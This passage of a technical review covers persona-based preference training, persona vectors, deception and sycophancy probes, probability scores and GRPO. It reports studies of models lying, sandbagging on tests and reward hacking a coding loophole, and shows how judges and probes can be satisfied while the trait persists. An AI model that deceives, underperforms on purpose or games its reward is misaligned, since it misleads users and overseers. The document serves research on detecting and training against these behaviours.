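One of their experiments suggests that the answers in a pair can be too easy to tell apart. At the strength they chose for steering the rejected answers, a separate reward model preferred the intended answer in 93.5% of pairs. At ten times that strength, the figure rose to 99.8%, but the average score on six standard tests fell from 76.9 to 68.8. They suggest that when the answers differ greatly, the model can tell them apart without learning anything subtle. Very strong steering also tends to damage the text, which could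 have the same effect.

### What filtering and length matching cost

The obvious fix for weak labels is to keep only the pairs where a judge finds the trait in the positive answer but not in the negative one. A perfect judge would keep 90% of model A's pairs and 36% of model B's, and every remaining label would match the trait.

Real judges make mistakes. A judge with the error rates used earlier (85% of real cases recognised, 10% false reports) would keep 33% of model B's pairs, and the share of labels that agree with the trait would rise from 60% to 91%. This large improvement requires two judgements per pair and three times as much generated text. But if the filter doesn't depend on length, the longer answer still wins in 90% of the remaining pairs, so length predicts the label about as well as the trait does. A judge that favours long answers would make this imbalance worse.

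Length matching addresses the confound instead. If the longer answer wins in 9,000 of 10,000 pairs, the researcher can balance the data by keeping the 1,000 exceptions and 1,000 of the others. This discards 80% of the data and doesn't improve label quality, which stays at 60% in model B. Applying both remedies would leave about 660 of the original 10,000 pairs for model B, compared with about 1,400 for model A. Model B, which has the weaker separation, therefore needs about twice as many pairs to yield the same amount of training data.

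The effect of balancing on the answers also varied by dataset. With the Stack Exchange data, Singhal and colleagues' balanced reward model led to much shorter answers (148 tokens instead of 257), which simulated raters preferred 57% of the time. With the RLCD data, the answers became only slightly shorter, and the raters preferred them 44% of the time.

Singhal and colleagues also tried adding pairs in which a question's own rejected answer counts as better than the preferred answer to a different question. This forces the reward model to check whether the answer fits the question. In the RLCD data, it reduced the reward model's correlation with length from 0.67 to 0.43 without lowering accuracy. But the policy trained with this reward model wrote longer answers than before, averaging 112 tokens instead of 94.

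### A stronger teacher for the preferred answer

If a model plays a persona badly, a researcher can have a better model write the answers. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) did this in *Open Character Training*, but only for the preferred answer in each pair. They trained three small chat models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) to adopt 11 personas, including sarcastic, loving and misaligned ones.

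Each persona had a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". A stronger model, GLM 4.5 Air, received the constitution in its system prompt and wrote the preferred answers to a set of questions. Each student, a smaller model, answered the same questions with no persona instruction, and its answers became the rejected ones. Each student was then trained on these pairs with DPO.

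Unlike opposed prompts, this arrangement doesn't require the student to be able to play the persona. The rejected answer also shows what the student would say by default, so training contrasts the persona with that behavior instead of with an opposite that the student may never show.

A second stage trained the student on 12,000 texts it had written itself, reflecting on its character or talking to a copy of itself. To test how well the persona held, Maiya and colleagues had the original model answer a question normally, then asked the trained one to "Tell me more". A classifier tried to recognise the persona from the second answer. On a scale where 1 is perfect, its scores after the DPO stage were 0.79 for Llama, 0.66 for Qwen and 0.84 for Gemma. After both stages, they were 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95. The pairs produced much of the final result, but a good part of it came from the second stage,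 whose data contained no contrasting pairs.

### When the author gives away the label

Using a different model on each side of a pair creates a new confound. In all of Maiya and colleagues' pairs, GLM wrote the preferred answer and the student wrote the other. Besides the persona, the answers may differ in vocabulary, layout, length, knowledge and anything else that distinguishes the two models.

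Under the formula for the weights, a feature that predicts the label correctly in 90% of pairs gets a weight of $\ln(0.9/0.1)$, or 2.2. At 99%, the weight is 4.6. If a feature such as "sounds like GLM" predicts the label correctly in every pair, no finite weight is large enough, and the loss keeps falling as the weight grows until something else stops the training. No persona can predict the label better. Stronger separation between the personas doesn't help, and neither does a judge that confirms the trait, because every pair the judge keeps still has the same two authors.

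Maiya and colleagues didn't test for this confound in their main experiments, but some of their results are consistent with it. They ranked about 150 traits by how much each student preferred to express them. The average correlation between the three students' rankings was 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving persona. They interpret this as the students converging on the same character, but the students had also all learned from the same teacher, GLM, and may have converged partly on its habits. GLM also judged which trait each answer showed, and Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that such model-based evaluation may be circular.

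Qwen's accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, rose from 59.5% to 70.2% when it was trained on a persona devoted to human flourishing, to 70.0% with the loving persona, and to 67.2% with the misaligned one. These personas have so little in common that the gain probably came from something all three training runs shared. It may have been the teacher, but the runs also shared their general questions and the second training stage.

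The confound also depends on the student. GLM's answers might resemble Qwen's more than Gemma's, in which case training with the same teacher and constitution would affect the two students differently. A researcher could measure the confound by having GLM answer the questions without the constitution and training a student to prefer those answers. Any change in the student would then be the effect of the teacher alone.

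### One teacher for both answers

The simplest way to keep an answer's authorship from predicting its label is to have the same model write both answers. Researchers who adapted the procedure to the Big Five traits had the teacher write the rejected answers as well, and found that this gave a cleaner direction of change, with less spillover into other traits. Training a student to show more of a trait and training it to show less also moved its parameters in opposite directions along the main axes of variation. This didn't happen when the student wrote the rejected answers.

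RLCD with LLaMA-30B already worked this way, because the larger model generated both answers and the smaller one was trained on them. Using the larger model brought no clear benefit. GPT-4 chose the trained model's helpfulness answers over the untrained model's 90.7% of the time when LLaMA-7B had generated the pairs, and 81.3% of the time when LLaMA-30B had. For outlines, the figures were 76.0% and 55.7%. A stronger model doesn't necessarily produce a more useful contrast, and $p$ and $q$ now describe the teacher's answers rather than the student's, so the separation has to be measured in the teacher.

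Using a single teacher also loses the main advantage of Maiya and colleagues' design, which is that the rejected answers show what the student would have said. Some of the training may therefore go into discouraging behaviour the student didn't have. The teacher can still write longer, warmer or more cautious answers under one prompt than under the other.

Sharing a teacher doesn't make the rest of the training neutral either. The Big Five researchers also trained a control version of Llama 3.1 8B, with instructions in its constitution not to vary on any of the five traits. Its rate of apologising when a user objected to a correct answer still shifted almost as much as that of the version trained to be more agreeable. Without the control, they could have attributed the agreeable version's whole shift to agreeableness.

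## Using activations or probabilities under the two prompts as scores

A preference label records only which of two answers came from the positive prompt, not how far apart the answers are, and an answer written without either prompt has no label. A researcher can instead use the model itself to score any answer. One method compares the answer's activations with those from the positive and negative answers. Another compares the answer's probability under each prompt. Both take little enough compute to run on every answer during training, because neither needs a judge once the contrast between the prompts is set up. But both scores also reflect whatever the prompts changed besides the trait.

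### The persona vector and how it tilts

Let $h(y)$ be the model's activations at one chosen layer, averaged over the tokens of the answer $y$. Let $A_+$ be the set of answers that show the trait and $A_-$ the set that don't. In symbols, the persona vector is

$$v = \frac{1}{|A_+|}\sum_{y \in A_+} h(y) \;-\; \frac{1}{|A_-|}\sum_{y \in A_-} h(y).$$

A new answer's score is its projection onto this vector,

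$$s(y) = h(y) \cdot v,$$

which multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results. The score is high if the activations lie far in the direction that leads from the negative answers to the positive ones. If $A_+$ is empty, as it was for "evil" in gpt-oss-20b, there is no vector to project onto.

Real activations have thousands of entries, but this example uses only two, one for honesty and one for length. Two models receive the same honest and dishonest prompts, and in both, the honest answers are longer by the same amount. The numbers are invented, and each pair gives honesty first and length second.

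| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average under the honest prompt | (5, 3) | (3, 3) |
| Average under the dishonest prompt | (1, 2) | (2.5, 2) |
| Persona vector | (4, 1) | (0.5, 1) |
| Angle between the vector and the honesty axis | 14° | 63° |
| Score of a short, honest answer at (4, 1) | 17 | 3 |
| Score of a long, dishonest answer at (1, 4) | 8 | 4.5 |

Model A's vector ranks the honest answer higher, and model B's ranks the long lie higher. The length gap is 1 in both models, so comparing answer lengths would not show which vector is safe to use. How far a vector tilts toward length depends on the size of the length gap relative to the separation in honesty.

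More answers would make the estimate of model B's vector more precise but wouldn't bring its direction closer to honesty. Matching the answers for length would, because the vector would become (0.5, 0). But random error can easily obscure the direction of a vector that short, so model B would still need more data than model A.

Training a probe on the two sets of answers has the same problem. A probe gives more weight to consistent differences, so a small difference in length that appears in every pair can count more than a larger but inconsistent difference in honesty.

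### Which kind of dishonesty the prompt asks for

Using the same text under both prompts removes differences between the answers. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) supplied the same statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", as the model's response after an honest prompt and after a dishonest one. They then trained a probe to tell from the activations which prompt had preceded the statement. They left out the last five tokens, so the probe usually couldn't use information about whether the statement turned out to be true.

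Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the prompts in two families. In the first, 16 pairs each target one type of deception, from white lies to forgery. The pair for partial truth, for example, contrasts "Provide the complete and full truth" with an instruction to leave out important details. The first family also has seven control pairs for behaviour that isn't deceptive, such as joking. The second family has 34 pairs that express plain honesty and dishonesty in different ways, such as "Always tell the truth" and "Always tell lies".

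The researchers trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the prompts, the statements, the layer and the tokens they averaged. The choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in how well the probes detected deception, and none of the other three explained more than 3%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the prompts explained 71.0%.

The wording hardly mattered in the ADHD study, but its prompts were reworded descriptions of the same persona. Many of these pairs call for different behaviour. The percentages also depend on how widely Natarajan and colleagues varied each factor, and they tried dozens of prompts but only three layers.

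They then tested the probes on ten datasets of Gemma's own deceptive and honest answers. A standard probe, trained with the instruction to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, had an average AUROC of 0.689. The single best pair, chosen on separate examples, raised this to 0.721. Picking the best type of deception for each dataset raised it to 0.797.

The gain varied widely between datasets. When the model had to convince a user of something false, the standard probe already scored 0.984. The same probe scored 0.374 on questions from the MASK benchmark, which pressures models to contradict facts they otherwise state correctly, so it tended to rate lies as more honest than true answers. A prompt pair about giving the convenient answer instead of the accurate one raised the score to 0.697. For sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, a prompt pair about concealment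 raised the score from 0.518 to 0.657.

One case may explain why the standard probe did so badly on MASK. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson whose instructions allow it to omit information to protect the company, and a customer asks whether Boeing knew about software faults in the 737 MAX. The standard probe classified a truthful reply as deceptive, while the probe for overt lies classified it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. This resembles the confound with obedience that von Klinski and colleagues found.

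Natarajan and colleagues conclude that a developer should decide which kind of deception matters most and write prompts for it, instead of looking for a universal detector. The figure of 0.797 is an overestimate of what this would achieve, because they chose the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. As a check, they chose the best probe on half of a dataset, and it also ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. As a second check, they had a model generate a new dataset for each type of deception. The matching probe beat the standard one on 12 of the 16 datasets, but was among the best three on only eight.

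So targeting helps, but the labels aren't very precise. Six of the 16 probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, gave such similar scores (an average correlation of 0.85) that they were probably detecting much the same thing. A score of 0.697 still means ranking about three in ten pairs wrongly. Probes trained directly on examples from each test dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contained the information, although some of it may have been specific to the dataset.

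The researchers' explanation is that these probes detect an intention to deceive. Using identical text under both prompts rules out differences in length or tone, but the activations could still contain traces of the instruction. A model made to repeat a fact after "Always tell lies" may not have formed any intention to deceive. The researchers tested the targeted probes only in Gemma 2 9B, so the best prompts for a given kind of lie could differ in another model.

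### Many personas in place of one pair

The contrast between a single pair of prompts also reflects the peculiarities of its two characters. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, try to average these out. For deception, they had Llama 3.2-3B play eight deceptive characters, including a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, and seven honest ones, including a whistleblower and an archivist. For sycophancy, they used five flatterers and enablers and five contrasting characters, including a critic and a tough-love mentor. Each character answered the same ten or twelve questions under two versions of its instructions.

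They average the activations over a character's answers to get one vector per character, then subtract the average of all the characters. This leaves a centred vector $\tilde v_p$ for each character $p$. They use these vectors in three ways:

1. They subtract the average honest character from the average deceptive one, and score new answers by projecting onto the result. With $D$ as the set of deceptive characters and $H$ as the set of honest ones, the direction is $d = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{p \in D} \tilde v_p - \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p \in H} \tilde v_p$.
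2. They apply principal component analysis to the characters' vectors, ignoring which characters are honest, and project onto the main direction of variation.
3. They reduce each answer to its projections onto the top three components, then train a probe on those three numbers using labelled examples.

The main component separated the harmful characters from the harmless ones for both traits, and the default persona fell near the harmless group. The researchers then tested the directions on five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets that had not been used to construct them. Without further training, the main component and the difference between averages both did better than chance, and usually better than the other components.

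Probes trained on the three projections also transferred better than probes trained on the full activations for most pairs of datasets. They sometimes did worse when the training and test examples came from the same dataset, as we would expect if the projection discards clues that are useful only within that dataset. For sycophancy, the datasets formed two groups. Ordinary probes worked well within a group but poorly across the two, and the projections helped most across groups. Combining the deceptive and sycophantic characters into one set also improved transfer between the two traits.

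Mahadik and Skapars report these results in charts and don't state an average gain. Part of any gain could come from giving the probe three numbers instead of thousands, since some datasets have only about a hundred training examples. To control for this, Mahadik and Skapars include random directions and components taken from the datasets themselves.

Using many characters removes only the traits that differ among them. The harsh critic, the sceptic, the contrarian and the blunt adviser all disagree readily, so the sycophancy direction probably contrasts flattery with criticism rather than with fair judgement. The paper is also inconsistent about its second model, Llama 3-8B. According to the main text, that model produced its own persona answers, but according to an appendix, the 3B model was used to construct the axes. It is unclear whether the method worked with two models' personas or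 only one's.

### Taking the contrast before the answer

Clark's method, AntiPaSTO, compares the activations at the last token of the honest and dishonest prompts, before the model has written any answer. The two sides can't yet differ in length, tone or refusals, so Clark doesn't have to match the answers. He reasons that if the model would go on to answer differently, something in the activations must already determine which way it will go.

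The argument assumes that the model has adopted the persona by then. If the model is going to refuse the dishonest prompt, the difference in activations may represent refusal instead of lying. If it is going to ignore the prompt, the difference may represent little more than the presence of the word "dishonest". Even when the answers would differ in honesty, the activations may also encode the length and tone of the coming answer. A researcher still has to generate some answers to find out which of these is happening.

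Clark uses the contrast for steering and doesn't test it as a score. He trains a small adjustment to the model's weights, controlled by a number, $\alpha$, rather than adding the average difference to the activations, because a direction that separates two prompts won't necessarily control behaviour. Setting $\alpha$ to +1 or −1 has to shift the activations in opposite directions along the contrast, while a further constraint keeps the text coherent. The training data is 800 pairs of unfinished prompts.

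He tests the result on 1,360 moral dilemmas that pit honesty against other values, and scores it from 0 to 100. The score rises when the dial changes answers about honesty in the intended direction. It falls when the dial changes them in the wrong direction, or changes answers to control questions about things like arithmetic or a favourite colour. He compares the dial with simply telling the model to be honest or dishonest.

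| Model | AntiPaSTO | Prompting | AntiPaSTO settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 38.7 | 0.0 | Default |
| Gemma-3-1B | 31.2 | 4.5 | Default |
| Gemma-3-4B | 5.5 | 0.6 | Default |
| Gemma-3-12B | 43.9 | 17.2 | Best exploratory run |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.2 | 0.0 | Default |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.3 | 2.6 | Default |
| Qwen3-14B | 25.7 | 0.0 or 8.3 (the paper gives both) | Best exploratory run |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 19.9 | Best exploratory run |

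AntiPaSTO beat simple prompting on every model in the table except Llama-3.1-8B, and Clark has no explanation for that failure. It also lost on the Instruct version of OLMo-3-7B after SFT, scoring 1.8 to prompting's 10.8, and both methods scored 0.0 on the OLMo-3 base model. For the three largest models, the table shows the best result from several random starting points, most of which failed, so those figures are not typical. On Gemma-3-1B, a more elaborate prompt written by GPT-4o-mini scored 13.0, which narrows AntiPaSTO's lead there. Adding an average difference to the activations scored 0.0 on the same model.

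These results don't fully fit the assumption that the model has to take up the persona. Prompting worked best in Llama-3.1-8B, where it scored well above AntiPaSTO, but it scored zero in the smallest Gemma, where AntiPaSTO did well. A model might represent a persona in its activations without acting on it, or the training might find a direction that affects more than honesty.

Some evidence supports the broader effect. In Gemma-3-1B, AntiPaSTO changed 29.9% of the honesty answers in the intended direction, but it also changed 47.0% of the answers to the control questions, whereas prompting changed only 13.4% of them. In OLMo-3-7B-Think, where the honest and dishonest prompts had the same average effect, turning the dial from −1 to +1 moved the honesty score by 0.8, the arithmetic score by 1.0 and the score for arbitrary preferences by 1.6. Removing the finished answers therefore doesn't guarantee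 that the contrast isolates honesty.

### Scoring an answer by its probability

A language model assigns a probability to every token of an answer, including an answer that it didn't write. A researcher can therefore take one finished answer, place it after each of the two prompts, and compare its probabilities. With $y_t$ as the answer's token number $t$, the score is

$$S(y) = \ln \pi(y \mid x, c_+) - \ln \pi(y \mid x, c_-) = \sum_t \ln \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, c_+, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, c_-, y_{<t})}.$$

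The amplification method described earlier uses a similar difference to choose the next token, whereas here the difference rates a finished answer.

If both prompts were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule makes $S(y)$ the log odds that the answer came from the positive prompt. A score of 3 means a probability of about 95%. The method is appealing because the score uses everything the model has learned about how the two personas write. Its weakness is that it measures which prompt the answer probably came from, and the trait is only one piece of evidence for that.

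Suppose an answer has 63 words. Three of them express the trait, such as the words that state whether a car passed its brake test, and the other sixty reflect only style. Each trait word adds 1.0 to the score if it matches the honest persona, and each style word adds 0.1. A word that matches the dishonest persona subtracts the same amount. If every word matches the honest persona, the trait words add 3 and the style words add 6.

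| Answer | Trait words | Style words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, in the honest persona's style | +3 | +6 | 9 |
| False, in the honest persona's style | −3 | +6 | 3 |
| True, in the dishonest persona's style | +3 | −6 | −3 |

The calm lie scores 6 points higher than the brash truth. Dividing by the number of words wouldn't change the ranking, because the answers are equally long. In a model that separated the personas more strongly, with each trait word worth 3.0, the brash truth would score 3 and the calm lie −3. So the same formula and prompts can reward honesty in one model and a manner of speaking in another.

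Refusals also distort the score. If one prompt is kind and the other cruel, and the model nearly always refuses the cruel one, an ordinary first word might have a 90% probability under the kind prompt and 5% under the cruel one. That adds $\ln(0.90/0.05)$, or about 2.9, to the score. This shifts every answer that isn't a refusal towards "kind", even if the answer itself is cruel.

### Probabilities as a training signal

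*Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) uses this score to improve on RLCD. The positive prompt tells the model to follow strict ethical guidelines, and the negative prompt allows it to produce any content regardless of ethics. As in RLCD, the model writes one answer under each prompt. It then scores both answers under both prompts, and the reward for the pair is $R = S(y_+) - S(y_-)$.

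They didn't use this reward in reinforcement learning, because they consider a score for pairs a poor fit for algorithms that reward single answers. (The formula does split into one score per answer, so someone else could.) Instead, they put it into DPO as a margin:

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x, y_+) - r(x, y_-) - \beta_1 \operatorname{clamp}(R)\big).$$

Here $r$ is DPO's own score for an answer, $\beta_1$ sets the strength of the margin, and the clamp keeps $R$ within fixed limits. Both values of $r$ are zero at the start of training, so a pair with a margin of 2 pushes the model with a strength of 0.88 out of 1, a pair with no margin with 0.5, and a pair with a margin of −2 with 0.12. If the probabilities suggest that the label is wrong, the pair still pushes weakly in the labelled direction.

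Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to explain directly why the score should work. They instead assume that a next token that improves the answer on the chosen trait should be more probable under the positive prompt, and that for every trait some pair of prompts makes this relationship exact. But a researcher may not have found that pair. The assumption fails when style words are more probable under the positive prompt but don't make the answer less harmful.

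The tests used Llama 2 models that had already learned to follow instructions. On a safety dataset, GPT-4 preferred the 7B model trained with this method in 43% of comparisons and the one trained with RLCD in 25%. A public model that scores harm also rated the method's answers as less harmful than RLCD's, at 1.92 compared with 3.32. In the most relevant comparison, against the same method without the probability score, the full method won 30% of the time, lost 17% and tied 53%. So the score helped somewhat with these prompts and these models, both of which are now old.

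### When the signal falls on style words

The invented example puts twice as much weight on style as on the trait. *RLCSD* (Pan, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, measured this kind of imbalance in real models. It compares a model's token probabilities with and without a hint. The hint is a worked solution, not a persona, so the paper's numbers can't be applied to persona prompts. But the signal has the same form, the difference between the log-probabilities a model assigns to the same text in two contexts.

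The model first attempts a problem on its own. The researchers then give the same model the problem with its solution and measure how much this changes the probability of each token in the original attempt. In principle, correct steps should become more probable and mistakes less probable. Several existing methods train on this signal because it scores every token, whereas a program that checks the final answer gives one score for the whole attempt.

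Most of the change concerned style. The average size of the signal was 0.263 on words and formatting such as "Wait", "Therefore" and paragraph breaks, but 0.083 on numbers, operators and mathematical symbols. A model that has seen the solution writes more briefly and with less hesitation, so training on the signal teaches the model to sound as if it already knows the answer. With the existing methods, answers became shorter during training and accuracy sometimes fell.

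The fix is to use two opposed contexts instead of one context and a default. Pan and colleagues show the model a correct solution in one context and wrong solutions, taken from its own failed attempts, in the other. Their signal for a token is its log-probability with the correct solution minus the log of its average probability across four wrong ones. Both contexts use the same template, which presents even a wrong solution as correct. Seeing any solution makes the model more direct, so much of that effect cancels in the subtraction, and the gap between style and task tokens narrows considerably.

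A program still checks each final answer, which determines whether training makes the attempt more or less likely. The hint signal only adjusts how strongly training affects each token, within fixed limits, and can't reverse the direction. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the maths result before the logic-puzzle result. "Checker only" is reinforcement learning without the hint signal.

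| Model | Before training | Checker only | RLCSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51.9 / 47.6 | 55.1 / 53.1 | 56.5 / 60.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.5 / 60.1 | 77.0 / 63.1 | 78.4 / 68.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.6 / 59.6 | 78.6 / 66.0 | 79.1 / 69.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 77.3 / 56.2 | 79.0 / 61.2 | 79.1 / 66.1 |

The gains over the checker alone are clear on the logic puzzles, at 3.3 to 7.4 points. On maths they range from 1.4 points down to 0.1, which is too small to mean much. The researchers tested the value of the opposed hints more directly by also running their method on Qwen3-4B with only the correct solution. That version reached 74.8% on maths, slightly below the untrained model, and 61.5% on logic. Adding the wrong solutions raised these scores to 78.4% and 68.2%. The same change improved two older methods by 1.0 and 1.4 points on maths but by less than a point on logic, so the benefit also depends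 on how the training uses the signal.

Subtraction may not help as much with persona prompts, even though they already have two opposed sides. The correct and wrong hints change the model's style in similar ways, so subtraction removes much of the change. An honest persona and a dishonest one can change style in opposite directions, with one becoming calmer and the other more effusive, and subtraction would preserve or even enlarge that difference. The researcher would first have to write prompts that give both personas the same manner.

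For most traits, there is also no program that can check the answer. When Pan and colleagues stopped letting the checker set the direction of training and used only their corrected signal, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 78.4% to 75.7% on maths and from 68.2% to 62.4% on logic, the largest drop from removing any single component. A researcher who trains on a persona score without an independent check is in a similar position.

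They compared two possible teachers for a small model by listing the tokens where teacher and student disagreed most. When the teacher was a general chat model, the list included "The", "If", "Thus" and paragraph breaks. When it was a model trained only on maths, the list was mostly digits and symbols. The chat model was slightly better at maths (34.9% against 32.5%), but its student did worse than the maths model's (15.7% against 20.7%). A researcher with two persona prompts could easily list the tokens that contribute most to $S(y)$ in the same way, separately for each model. If greetings and exclamation marks top the list, the score mostly measures style.

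## What reinforcement learning does with a weak or confounded score

During reinforcement learning, a flaw in the score affects the policy at every step, and some algorithms enlarge the flaw first.

### How GRPO turns scores into training

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common algorithm for reinforcement learning. The policy writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm compares each answer's score $r_i$ with the rest of the group. The result is the answer's advantage,

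$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average score and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, in proportion to its size. If all the scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question.

Suppose a judge scores eight answers for honesty. Seven score 50, and the eighth scores 54 only because it is longer and the judge slightly favours length. In a second group, seven answers again score 50, but the eighth is much more honest and scores 90.

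| | Gap caused by length | Gap caused by honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 54 | 90 |
| Group average | 50.5 | 55 |
| Standard deviation | 1.32 | 13.2 |
| Highest score minus average | 3.5 | 35 |
| Advantage of the highest-scoring answer | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| Advantage of each other answer | −0.38 | −0.38 |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives a trivial difference in length the same weight as a large difference in honesty. If one answer in a group of $n$ scores higher than the others and the others tie, its advantage is $\sqrt{n-1}$ whatever the size of the gap.

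How often this happens depends on how often the policy shows the trait. If half of its answers do, fewer than 1% of groups of eight will have the trait in every answer or in none. If only 2% do, about 85% of groups will have no answer with the trait, and only confounds and random errors can separate the scores in those groups. So a score that works well for a policy that often shows the trait can mostly train a policy that rarely shows it to change the length of its answers.

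Some variants of GRPO, such as Dr. GRPO, subtract the average but don't divide by the standard deviation. RLOO, a related algorithm, compares each answer with the average of the others, so the highest-scoring answers above would get advantages of 4 and 40. If the groups from the policy that shows the trait 2% of the time look like one or the other column of the table, the length groups outweigh the honesty groups by nearly six to one with the division, but the honesty groups have almost twice the weight of the length groups without it.

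Dropping the division doesn't remove the confound, though. If every group looked like the first column, the policy would still learn to write longer answers. It might learn this almost as quickly, because common optimisers such as Adam rescale small updates.

### Why accurate rankings are not enough

A score can also rank answers correctly but barely separate the ones that the policy writes. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that training on such a score is slow. Let $V$ be the variance of the scores across the initial policy's answers to a question, averaged over the training questions. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

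$$V^{-1/3}.$$

Accuracy, the share of answer pairs the reward model ranks correctly, doesn't appear in this bound. A perfectly accurate reward model can still give nearly identical scores to all the answers the policy is likely to produce.

In the honesty example, suppose each honest answer scores 40 points more than each dishonest one. The variance is $40^2 \times p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of honest answers. This is 400 for a policy that is honest half the time and about 31 for one that is honest 2% of the time. With everything else equal, the second policy's minimum training time is about 2.3 times as long. The real difference could be much larger, because the theorem gives only a lower limit on training time.

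The proof assumes infinitely small training steps and exact gradients, whereas real training estimates gradients from a sample of answers. The bound also depends on answer length, the penalty for moving away from the original model, and how strongly the parameters affect the logits. Razin and colleagues proved two further results only for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer. First, a perfectly accurate reward model can train such a policy arbitrarily slowly while a very inaccurate one trains it fast. Second, which of two reward models works better can depend on the policy being trained.

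The setup in the proof of the second result resembles the case where one model adopts a persona and another refuses it. A question has two good answers, and each of two reward models rewards only one of them. A policy that sometimes writes the first answer learns quickly from the reward model that rewards it, but a policy that almost never writes that answer gets the same low score nearly every time, so it has little to learn from.

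To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with RLOO. They used a separate reward model in place of human preferences and treated its scores as the "true" reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of answers from the policy and answers from an existing dataset. They made a sixth by compressing the true reward, which kept every ranking but shrank the gaps between answers' scores. The table shows four of the scores they used, on a common scale.

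| Score used for training | Variance across the policy's answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Reward model trained only on the existing dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% |

The compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training questions), training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with a score's variance and −0.28 with its accuracy on the policy's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of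 them built to be accurate and slow, so they don't show that accuracy is generally harmful.

High variance can also come from a confound. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, the least accurate model's scores varied most across answers for every policy. Policies trained with it gained the most on their training score, but their true reward didn't rise more than with the other models. With longer training, an imperfect score can make the true reward fall. Which of the four reward models worked best depended on the policy, as the theory predicts. The policies had at most 3 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

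GRPO partly makes up for a weak score because it divides each score's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If every score in a group shrank towards the average by the same factor, the advantages would stay the same. The theorem covers training without this division. Researchers who use GRPO to speed up training on a weak persona score should therefore expect it to amplify the score's errors as well as the trait.

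### When a judge and a persona vector disagree

A small student study from 2026 shows how training can satisfy one measure of sycophancy without satisfying another. It used only one base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In each multiple-choice question, the user said they were fairly sure of a wrong answer. The student trained the model with GRPO, using groups of four answers, then compared it with the original on 200 new questions.

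The student computed a persona vector for sycophancy from five pairs of opposed prompts and measured each answer's projection onto it. The vector passed the usual test. Adding twice the vector to the model's activations raised the judge's sycophancy score from 4 to 90 out of 100, and the text stayed coherent.

Each reward in the table starts with one point for a correct answer. The judge's penalty is its score for how far the answer defers to the user's belief, divided by 100. The projection penalty is measured in standard deviations of the original model's projections.

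| Reward | Change in the judge's score | Change in the projection |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | −2.97 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Correctness minus the judge's penalty, first run | −4.43 | +0.29 |
| Correctness minus the judge's penalty, second run | −7.48 | +0.22 |
| Correctness minus both penalties | −1.69 (not significant) | −2.76 |

When the reward included only the judge's penalty, the judge rated the answers as less deferential, but the projection rose by about a tenth of a standard deviation in both runs, indicating slightly more sycophancy. When the student added the projection as a second penalty, the projection fell by more than one standard deviation, and the judge's score didn't change significantly.

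The combined reward gave the projection penalty much more influence than the judge penalty. Lowering the projection by one standard deviation earned as much as lowering the judge's score from 100 to 0. GRPO compares answers by their total reward, so the part that varies most within a group largely decides which answers it reinforces. A smaller weight on the projection might have worked better, but the student didn't test one.

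Neither measure is clearly the right one. The vector came from prompts to praise and validate the user as well as agree, while the judge scored only deference to the user's stated answer. The policy could have become less flattering, which would lower the projection, while deferring as much as before. In the run with both penalties, about 73% of the fall in the projection came from changes in the text, and the rest came from changes in how the trained model processed the same text. A vector that works for steering can therefore be a poor training target.

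### What happens as a penalty becomes less accurate

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task. A benchmark of ways to prevent it tested how accurate a penalty needs to be. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems that contained a loophole, and subtracted points whenever a detector flagged an answer as a hack. With no penalty, the trained model exploited the loophole in about 79% of test answers.

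| Detector behind the penalty | Result after training |
|---|---|
| Perfectly accurate | Almost no hacking, and better programming than after training without a loophole |
| Correct labels with 10% flipped at random | 15% hacking on average, because one run learned to hack |
| Probe, about 80% accurate during training | No hacking |
| Language model as judge, about 50% accurate during training | Still some protection, but clearly worse programming |

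Less accurate penalties led to worse programming, with a correlation of 0.75 between accuracy and performance. Accuracy was not significantly related to hacking. Each setting had only three runs, and most runs either had no hacking or ended with a hacking rate of 40% to 60%.

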